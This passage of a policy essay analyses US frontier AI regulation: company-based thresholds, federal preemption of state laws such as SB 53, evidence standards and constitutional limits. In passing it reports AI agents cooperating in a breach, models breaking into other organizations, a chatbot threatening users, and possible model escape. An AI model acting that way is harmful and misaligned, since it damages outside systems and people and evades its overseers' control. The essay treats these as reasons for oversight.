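Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that the law apply to companies rather than models. Their sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year developing general-purpose AI. They compare AI developers with banks, which American law often regulates as institutions because a safe bank product can become risky overnight if the bank's procedures fail. Drug law, by contrast, starts with the product because a medicine rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

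A company-based law could cover dangers that don't come from any single large model. A spy might steal a training method without touching a model's weights, or an employee might sabotage the systems that monitor models. Many small models could together do damage that none could do alone. The Hugging Face breach, in which hundreds of agents cooperated, makes this last danger more credible than it was in 2025.

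It would also avoid arguments about what counts as a new model. Under SB 53, for instance, a company and the state can disagree about whether an update is big enough to need its own report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have companies report at regular intervals on any dangerous abilities they find in their systems, and separately on major decisions that raise the risk.

A developer might try to stay below the spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labour law already have ways of treating related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious in an industry with so few firms. Their argument is convincing, and the FRONTIER Act already adds affiliates' spending together. Accountants would still have to decide which research spending counts, but that should matter only for companies near the threshold.

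The objection that dangerous abilities may spread to small developers is harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer for risky systems behind the frontier. Strict limits on who may possess powerful models would threaten personal liberty, and might not work without cooperation between countries. Ball and Ramakrishnan favour investing heavily in defences for critical infrastructure, and argue that the largest developers would still need special rules because their systems would pose the newest risks. That is a good reason to have a company-based law, but not to rely on it alone.

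Existing American laws are partly company-based, because their heaviest duties depend on a developer's revenue. But the safety framework that SB 53 requires has to cover only a company's frontier models, so its smaller models can be left out. Legislators could keep the present threshold and extend the duties to everything the company builds, as LawAI proposes for incident reports. This would achieve much of what Ball and Ramakrishnan want without a new way to identify developers.

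### How can a threshold stay current?

A legislature can let an agency change the threshold, require regular reviews, or set a date on which the law expires. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds through a delegated act, a measure that takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects. The Center for Data Innovation notes that the AI Act cites more efficient algorithms and hardware as reasons to amend them. The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 operations as posing systemic risk, and a developer above that figure can argue that its model poses none.

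California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions each year, but they take effect only if legislators pass them. This gives elected representatives more control but takes longer. The Center for Data Innovation would rather have the federal testing centre, CAISI, develop a definition that is based on capabilities relevant to the risks and could change as models improve. That would help with efficient models, but not with a developer that avoids testing.

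The FRONTIER Act would require a review of its thresholds at least every two years, but the Under Secretary could only raise them. The Under Secretary would also have to consider advances in efficiency, which are often a reason to lower the thresholds. Suppose that in 2028 a new method produces a model as dangerous as today's best with only 10^25 operations. The Commission could designate that model, but the Under Secretary would have to wait for Congress to act. Letting the Under Secretary lower the threshold, with notice and a right of appeal, would fix this.

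Congress would have to grant such a power clearly. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* discusses the end of Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so an agency can't count on a vague definition to give it room to adapt.

An expiry date forces legislators to revisit a law, but useful provisions can lapse because of an unrelated quarrel. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies that share information about cyber threats, lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025. Political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A scheduled review is therefore usually better than an expiry date for safety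 duties.

### What a federal floor or ceiling would do to a state law

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law. Congress can also specify which state laws it displaces. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may require employers to pay more.

Suppose Congress requires large developers to hire an auditor once a year to check that they follow their own safety plans. A state then requires an audit every six months, by an auditor the state chooses, who must also judge whether the plan is good enough. If the federal law sets a floor, the state law remains in force, and one of the state audits could probably satisfy the federal requirement too. If the federal law sets a ceiling, the state law is preempted and the company needs only the yearly federal audit.

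A federal floor is harder to apply when a state law is stricter in one way and weaker in another. If a state chose the auditor but required audits every two years instead of yearly, someone would have to decide whether its law was "more protective" than the federal one. Comparing each requirement separately would keep the state's tougher auditor and the federal yearly schedule. If the laws were compared as a whole, the result would depend on which side's preferred provision was given more weight. A federal statute should therefore specify which comparison to use and who makes it.

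### From the Senate vote to the FRONTIER Act

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to impose a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI, without first passing a national safety law. Republican governors asked their party's leaders to drop the moratorium in a letter published by the Republican Governors Association, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July.

President Trump renewed the effort in November, when he called for "one Federal Standard" (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders opposing any preemption, according to NIADA's *State AGs send letter to Congress on AI regulations*. On 11 December Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous"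 AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund.

The order did not itself cancel any state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argued that the president has no authority to do that. He is right that a president can't repeal a state law by order, but lawsuits and the threat of losing money can still discourage states from passing laws. On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a statute setting a "minimally burdensome national standard".

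The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried another route on 1 July, when it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. In it, the commission argues that a law like Colorado's original AI Act is "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law. The FTC can argue that a conflict exists, but a court would have to agree, and policy statements don't bind courts.

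In June, Jay Obernolte and Trahan had released a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. The affected laws included frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois, and a California law requiring developers to publish summaries of their training data. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the draft would turn the existing floor for state laws into a federal ceiling (Roll Call).

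### What section 9(b) would displace

The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, is narrower than the June draft, but its preemption has no expiry date. Section 9(b) would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's office says the provision is aimed at laws such as SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

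The meaning of "new" could be disputed in court. California might argue that SB 53 imposes nothing new because it was already in force. But section 9(b) also stops states from enforcing covered laws, and the sponsors' summary suggests that they meant to displace existing state laws. A state would have a stronger case for keeping a law that merely repeated the federal duties.

States could still enforce laws that don't single out AI developers, including ordinary negligence and consumer protection law. They could also regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. SB 53's whistleblower protections would probably remain in force, since they fall outside the three areas. State attorneys general could also opt in to receive federal reports and enforce many federal duties.

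The bill's ban on state incident reporting rules covers more developers than its own reporting duty. Only developers with models above 10^26 operations would have to report incidents to the federal government, but the ban in section 9 covers state reporting rules for "an AI model" of any size. If thieves stole a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, its developer would owe no report under the federal act, and a state could not require one through a law aimed at AI developers. Nor could California follow LawAI's recommendation to extend its reporting duty to smaller models. Even if Congress wants to limit state rules, it shouldn't displace state duties for companies on which it imposes no duties itself.

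Trahan's November outline would make this clause a federal minimum, preempting only weaker state laws. The federal 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident would presumably replace SB 53's usual 15 days, but Illinois could keep an audit requirement stricter than the federal one. Without the full text, it is unclear who would decide which law is stricter.

### How federal opposition helped to stop a Utah bill

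The White House can also influence state law without preemption. In early 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, sponsored HB 286, which would have covered developers of models above 10^26 operations. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), developers earning at least $500 million a year would have had to publish a safety plan and report incidents to a state office within 15 days. They would also have needed a child protection plan for any chatbot with a million monthly users that minors could foreseeably reach. The bill would also have allowed whistleblowers to sue.

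On 12 February the White House wrote to the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill had much in common with SB 53 and had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. The letter had no legal force, and other objections may have helped to stop the bill. Fiefia says he withdrew it and will bring it back in the coming session. In June he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary with 69.5 per cent of the vote, so most of his party's voters evidently didn't reject him for opposing the White House on this issue.

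Section 9(b) as introduced would block most of a revived HB 286, though probably not the child protection plan. Under Trahan's floor, Utah could keep any parts stricter than federal law, which would not include the incident deadline.

### One national rulebook or several?

Technology companies argue that different state laws make it expensive to offer the same product nationwide. Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), says small firms suffer most and may withdraw services from some states. He gives the example of laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal information they can use to do it (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

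CCIA's chief economist, Trevor Wagener, estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue that he expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises productivity. Broadband Breakfast notes that CCIA chose those assumptions itself, and CCIA represents technology companies with an interest in the outcome. Its count of 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025 is better evidence that companies have many rules to follow, but it doesn't show how often those laws conflict.

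The cost argument is also weaker for frontier safety laws, which are largely alike and mainly burden very large companies. A small firm selling a hiring tool in several states is more likely to struggle with differing rules, but section 9(b) would leave most of those rules in place. A better argument for federal control of frontier safety is that a catastrophe would cross state lines and the federal government has the intelligence agencies and weapons experts. It also seems odd for California's legislature to set safety terms for a model that the whole country uses.

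State officials answer that Congress has had time to act and hasn't. Fiefia calls states "laboratories of democracy", and the FRONTIER Act's heavy borrowing from state laws supports his view. California is still experimenting, and on 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom presented an 85-page plan in Washington as "a template" for federal law. It calls for companies to disclose losses of control and for auditors to assess risks accurately (Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan, as Trump aides struggle* (2026)). Under a federal ceiling, California could not enact these changes itself.

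Four days later the National Governors Association published principles under which the federal government would handle national and international risks, while states would keep their authority to protect consumers, workers and children, as PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports. Two Democrats, Wes Moore of Maryland and Josh Stein of North Carolina, led the work with two Republicans, Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah. The governors also said they would judge any preemption proposal against the association's existing principles of federalism (Townhall (2026)).

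This division is close to the one in the FRONTIER Act, which covers how companies develop models and leaves most uses to the states. The governors and the bill's sponsors therefore disagree less than one would expect from the argument over preemption. But a state that accepts federal leadership on catastrophic risk may still want its own law in case the federal one is weak or nobody enforces it. A federal floor would allow that, though companies would have to produce some duplicate reports and audits, which they can afford. A floor seems the better choice for frontier safety while the federal agency is untested. Congress could reconsider a ceiling once the agency has shown it can do the job.

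On 22 November, Obernolte said Congress could still pass the Great American AI Act by the end of the year. On a panel on 1 December, Butler did not expect any comprehensive AI bill to become law within a year, and Fiefia wasn't confident that one would. Utah may well debate Fiefia's bill again before Congress decides whether states can pass bills like it.

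## What decides where a given law should sit?

The choice between a voluntary commitment, a disclosure duty and a stricter rule depends most on how bad a harm could be and whether anyone could undo it. If a mistake could be disastrous and permanent, the law has to bind companies before it happens. If victims can recover and sue, lighter duties may be enough. Weak evidence is more often a reason to start with reversible duties that produce information than a reason to wait.

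### Which way each consideration pushes

Which kind of duty will work depends partly on how similar firms are and how well the regulator can measure results. A company's ability to pay limits what lawsuits can achieve. The table lists eight more considerations.

| Consideration | What it favours |
|---|---|
| **Severe or irreversible harm** | Binding duties before release, and a power to stop a model |
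| **Weak evidence** | Duties to test, record and report; rules that are easy to change |
| **Fast technical change** | General duties, with the details in guidance |
| **A regulator with few experts** | Simple rules that an ordinary inspector can check |
| **High fixed compliance costs** | Lighter duties for small firms |
| **Risk of capture by industry** | Published decisions and little room for private bargaining |
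| **Foreign competition** | Short delays before release, but strict protection against theft |
| **US constitutional limits** | Duties to act or report facts; powers that the statute spells out |

These considerations often conflict. AI changes quickly, which favours general duties, but a regulator with few experts can enforce only simple ones. Congress can ease that conflict by paying for more experts. Even the Cato Institute, a critic of regulation, agrees with the White House that good AI policy requires extensive technical expertise inside the government.

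Compliance costs fall hardest on small firms because they have less revenue to cover a fixed cost, as Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026) points out about state privacy laws. If a safety plan and audit cost $2 million a year whatever the company's size, a developer with $500 million in revenue spends 0.4 per cent of it, while a start-up with $5 million spends 40 per cent. Exempting the start-up would remove that cost but leave the public exposed if its model is dangerous. The government could instead pay to test the few models from small developers that cause concern.

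Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains enough influence over its regulator to shape the rules in its own favour. *Rules for Robots*, Broughel's 2023 paper for the free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute, argues that this is especially likely when a handful of companies dominate a market. Broughel also warns that agencies add rules without repealing old ones, which helps the large companies that can best afford to comply. He is therefore very sceptical of licences. But self-regulation gives the same companies even more control, and Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation* blames two decades of it for many of the harms of social media. The risk of capture is therefore a reason to limit private negotiation between officials and companies, whether a law is strict or lenient.

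*December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Trump administration justified its December 2025 order against state AI laws partly by the need to compete with China. Frazier made a similar argument to a House subcommittee, warning that "parochial, unneighborly state laws" could stall AI in America while rival countries direct their resources towards it. The strength of this argument depends on how much a particular rule slows developers down. A duty to report incidents, which China also imposes, delays nothing, but a three-month review before every release could erase much of a developer's lead.

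Protection against theft is different because it preserves a lead. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin considers it "entirely possible" that the Chinese government is stealing model weights from American companies. He suggests that Congress could make companies secure their weights before they train more powerful models. The precaution makes sense even though he offers no proof of theft.

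### How much evidence should a law need?

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that evidence should inform AI policy and that policy should help produce more of it. When experts disagree about a risk, the paper wants policymakers to look for ways to gather evidence faster. Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* adds that governments should help scientists form a consensus, including on what remains uncertain. Three of the paper's 20 authors, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Chayes, had led the group that advised Governor Newsom after he vetoed SB 1047. Their approach has therefore already influenced a binding law, SB 53.

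Seventeen of the 20, including Li, had published an essay in 2024 that put more emphasis on caution. They wrote that the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" if policymakers wanted "highly committal policy". In his veto message, Newsom likewise asked for practices "rooted in science and fact". Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell replied to the essay in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), several months before the longer article appeared. They agree that evidence is indispensable, but argue that demanding too much of it before acting can make it harder to get.

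Companies control much of the evidence about AI's harms. In February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause, so outside researchers could not learn much from it. Some harms are also hard to measure, and there is no record of disasters that have never happened. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart in 1986, and engineers neglected warnings partly because of that record.

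Casper and colleagues also distrust the motives behind some demands for proof. They compare recent arguments against AI laws with a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress that too little was known about tobacco to act. S. J. Green, a former research head at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also complain that the 2024 essay did not disclose five authors' ties to technology companies. The essay later carried a note that some authors had unlisted affiliations. Such ties are a reason to read the essay carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

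Casper and colleagues' solution is to separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food law, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is process regulation. They accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, though not always a decisive one. But they think weak evidence is a reason to adopt a process rule, because the rule will supply the missing evidence.

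They list 15 measures of this second kind, including a register of frontier models, outside risk assessments, records of computing use and incident reports. Another would let courts compare a developer's safety documents with those of its competitors. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had nine of the 15 fully in place and the United States had one, a government AI institute. SB 53 has since introduced several others in California.

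This is a persuasive case for reporting duties, but process regulation is too broad a category. It includes both registration forms, which cost almost nothing to fill in, and independent risk assessments, which can be expensive and intrusive. Process rules can also produce poor evidence. SB 53's safety frameworks, for example, are hard to compare.

The two groups of researchers now disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both want laws that generate evidence, and both would ask for more proof before a ban than before a reporting duty. It is harder to decide what to do about a severe risk when good evidence may arrive only with the disaster. Beckwith (2025) notes in *Experts call for science- and evidence-based AI policy* that policy fields differ in what they accept as credible evidence. For example, a drug regulator expects clinical trials, but an aviation regulator will act on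 an engineer's analysis of a crash that hasn't happened. Laws on AI catastrophes will have to rely mostly on this kind of analysis.

Broughel would make legislators follow four steps that American agencies are already supposed to use: show that a problem exists, define the result they want, list the alternatives (including doing nothing), and rank them. The problem has to be "substantial and typically systemic", so a few striking examples are not enough. He also wants evidence that the proposed solution would work. He points out that delay can also kill, citing estimates that regulation held up golden rice, a crop engineered to prevent vitamin A deficiency, by as much as ten years.

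Broughel's second and third steps would improve many AI bills. The first is harder to apply to a catastrophe, and he makes an exception for harms that are fairly likely, devastating and irreversible, such as those from software that would probably make dangerous pathogens easy to produce. For most other risks he prefers to wait and see, and he presumes an AI apocalypse would have early signs. The break-ins of 2026 look like such signs. They satisfy his first step for hacking by AI agents, since more than one developer's models broke into other organizations, but they don't prove that a catastrophe is likely.

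Broughel also compares prevention through regulation with resilience, which means relying on markets and growing wealth to cope with whatever happens. Across eight scenarios for artificial general intelligence, he finds resilience better in four and prevention clearly better in none, so he concludes that resilience should be the default. But counting scenarios ignores how likely each one is and how much is at stake. He even leaves the choice open when the risk is existential and prevention would be cheap, where the case for prevention should be strongest.

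The Cato Institute's writers are closer to the middle than their opposition to "heavy-handed" rules might suggest. For Londono, a light touch allows some action but avoids rigid rules that could smother a technology before people understand its benefits. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain in Senator Cantwell’s Frontier AI*, he says a federal framework could help consumers and industry if it preempts state laws, and he prefers flexible, voluntary standards to prescriptive ones. His colleagues add that existing laws on fraud, discrimination and consumer protection already apply to AI. That is a good argument against duplicating those laws, but most of them punish harm after it happens.

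### When is it worth waiting for evidence?

Broughel warns against "Pascal's mugging", the argument that reducing even a tiny chance of human extinction justifies any sacrifice. When a harm is smaller and more likely, legislators can use ordinary arithmetic to compare acting with waiting.

Suppose a rule costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion harm by either 1 or 0.1 percentage points, with equal probability. If the larger figure is right, the rule prevents $500 million of expected harm a year, for a net gain of $300 million. If the smaller one is right, it prevents $50 million, for a net loss of $150 million. On average, the rule gains $75 million a year.

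A legislature could instead spend $20 million and a year finding out which figure is right, then adopt the rule only if it is worthwhile. From the second year it would expect to gain $150 million a year, because it would have an even chance of gaining $300 million and would otherwise neither gain nor lose. Or it could adopt the rule now, do the same study during the first year, and repeal the rule if it isn't worthwhile.

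| Expected total gain | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Adopt the rule and keep it** | $75 million | $150 million | $225 million |
| **Study first, then decide** | –$20 million | $130 million | $280 million |
| **Adopt now, study and review** | $55 million | $205 million | $355 million |

Studying before adopting a rule overtakes adopting a permanent rule in the third year. Adopting the rule now and reviewing it does better than either from the second year on. It stays $75 million ahead of studying first because the rule protects the public during the study.

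This result depends most on whether the legislature can repeal the rule. If it can't, the third option gains only $75 million a year after the first year, for a total of $130 million after two years and $205 million after three. Studying first then catches up in the second year and is ahead in the third. This is why Broughel's warning about rules piling up matters, and why he wants licensing laws to expire unless strong evidence shows that they work.

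But a legislature that waits may also fail to act when the study supports the rule. Suppose there is only an even chance that it will act on the study, whatever the result. After the first year, a rule already in force then gains an average of $112.5 million a year, compared with $75 million for studying first, because missing a good rule costs $300 million a year in this example, twice as much as keeping a bad one. Congress has found it hard to pass any AI safety law, so failing to adopt a good rule is at least as realistic as failing to repeal a bad one. A scheduled review by an agency that can loosen or tighten the rule would reduce both risks.

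Adopting the rule before the study makes sense only if the larger effect has more than a one in three chance of being right. At one in five, the rule would lose $60 million a year on average, so it would be better to study first.

The example also assumes that a year's study gives the right answer. The study would have to use tests, near misses and companies' internal records, because even the larger effect amounts to one fewer disaster in a century, which a year of waiting to see whether the harm occurs wouldn't reveal. Officials may be able to get that evidence only if the law requires developers to provide it. The example further assumes that companies can start and stop complying without extra cost. Waiting looks better if they have to spend heavily at the beginning, and worse if society could never recover from the harm, because a later law can't make up for it.

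### What the US Constitution allows

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as to silence them. Under a 1985 Supreme Court decision, *Zauderer*, a state can usually require a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about its services, if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Courts are more suspicious of laws that require an opinion. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. The same court had just blocked another California law that required companies to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful material. Those assessments were confidential, so a court can block a reporting law even if the public never sees the reports.

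A law that requires dates, test scores and incident reports is therefore less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than one that requires a developer's views on catastrophic risk. SB 53 requires both. A developer could cite the two California cases against it, and the state could reply that SB 53 concerns the hazards of the company's own product, not its opinions about other people's speech. The state has the better argument, but legislators can reduce the legal risk by requiring conduct, such as running a test, and only a factual record of it. The First Amendment doesn't apply in Europe, so the Code of Practice can call for developers to argue in writing that their risks are acceptable.

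A power to stop a model could raise a different problem if the model's output or weights count as protected speech. The Florida judge in the Character.AI case wasn't prepared to decide at that early stage that a chatbot's output is speech. In 2000 another federal court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code but gave the government some room to regulate what the code does. So an order aimed at a model's ability to break into networks would be easier to defend than one aimed at its political output. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, discusses the danger that officials could use shutdown powers against speech, and points to a clear catastrophic-risk threshold and a hearing before a judge as limits on their discretion.

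The Supreme Court has also made it harder for agencies to rely on vague statutes. Since 2022 it has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of great economic and political importance. In 2024 it ruled that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not use in-house judges to fine people for fraud, because the defendants were entitled to a jury. Congress can still delegate a good deal, but an AI statute should specify which models an agency can stop, on what evidence, and which court hears the case. These rulings limit how far American lawmakers can follow the advice to pass principles now and let regulators fill in the details.

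### A model that can hack and a tool that screens job applicants

Several proposals treat frontier models separately from software that makes decisions about people. *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public* (Schonander and MacCarthy, 2026) recommends two laws, one for catastrophic risks from frontier models and another for decision tools and consumer harms. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes a plan by Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee. Her plan would require continuous testing of frontier models, and independent auditors would check federal safeguards before release. For employment, health care and credit, she calls instead for human oversight and a way to challenge decisions that AI has influenced.

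| | Frontier model with advanced hacking ability | Hiring-screening tool |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm** | Could shut down a hospital or power grid; nobody can recall stolen data or copied weights | A lost job, for which a court can award pay |
| **Evidence** | Real break-ins, but no good estimate of the chance of a catastrophe | Employers' records of whom the tool accepts and rejects |
| **Pace of change** | New abilities within months | The software changes, but the test of fairness changes little |
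| **Regulator** | Some expertise in intelligence and testing agencies | Long experience of discrimination, less of software |
| **Companies** | Perhaps a dozen, mostly rich | Many suppliers and employers, some of them small |
| **Risk of capture** | High, because officials depend on a few companies for information | Lower, because the companies are more numerous and applicants can sue |
| **Foreign competition** | A strong concern | A minor one |

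For the hacking model, these considerations support legally requiring the developer to test the model and plan for its risks before release or extensive internal use, and to have an outside team check the work. A few precise rules could cover matters experts already agree on, such as isolating test agents from the internet and protecting the weights. The developer should have to report an escape promptly to officials and to the owner of any system the model enters. Officials would also need a temporary power to stop the model, with quick access to a judge. The companies can afford all this, and the harm could be too large for lawsuits to remedy.

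A long delay before release would also have a drawback. The Cato Institute (2026) argues that well-staffed attackers could do much of what a frontier model does by using a weaker one, so defenders need the best models to stay ahead. It also says people should take loss of control of frontier AI seriously. A law could address both concerns by letting hospitals, utilities and software makers use the model to repair their systems before anyone else gets it. The June executive order already provides for this kind of early access, but developers take part voluntarily.

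For the hiring tool, regulators can measure results directly. As a rule of thumb, federal guidelines from 1978 treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of possible discrimination. If a tool accepts 50 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the women's rate is 72 per cent of the men's, and the employer should have to explain why. A small employer may have too few applicants for the ratio to mean much, so the supplier could combine results from many customers. A law could require this calculation every year and give applicants the right to know that software is screening them and to ask a person to reconsider the result.

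Existing discrimination law can cover much of the rest. In 2024 a federal judge let a rejected job applicant's claims proceed against Workday, which makes screening software, on the theory that it had acted as the employers' agent. Private lawsuits have mattered more since April 2025, when President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based on unequal results alone.

Even a modest law needs to be clear about what it covers and needs someone to enforce it. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to notify applicants and have the tools independently audited for bias every year. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. The law covers only tools that replace a person's judgement or substantially assist it, and employers largely decide for themselves whether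 their tools meet that test, so some of those that posted nothing may have been complying.

Neither design would work well for the other product. Notices and yearly statistics would not stop a model from shutting down a hospital. Government testing before release would delay thousands of hiring tools without settling whether they are fair, because the same tool can treat one employer's applicants fairly and another's unfairly. A hiring tool built on a frontier model could fall under both laws. The developer would then be responsible for the model's hacking ability, and the employer would be responsible for which applicants the tool rejects.
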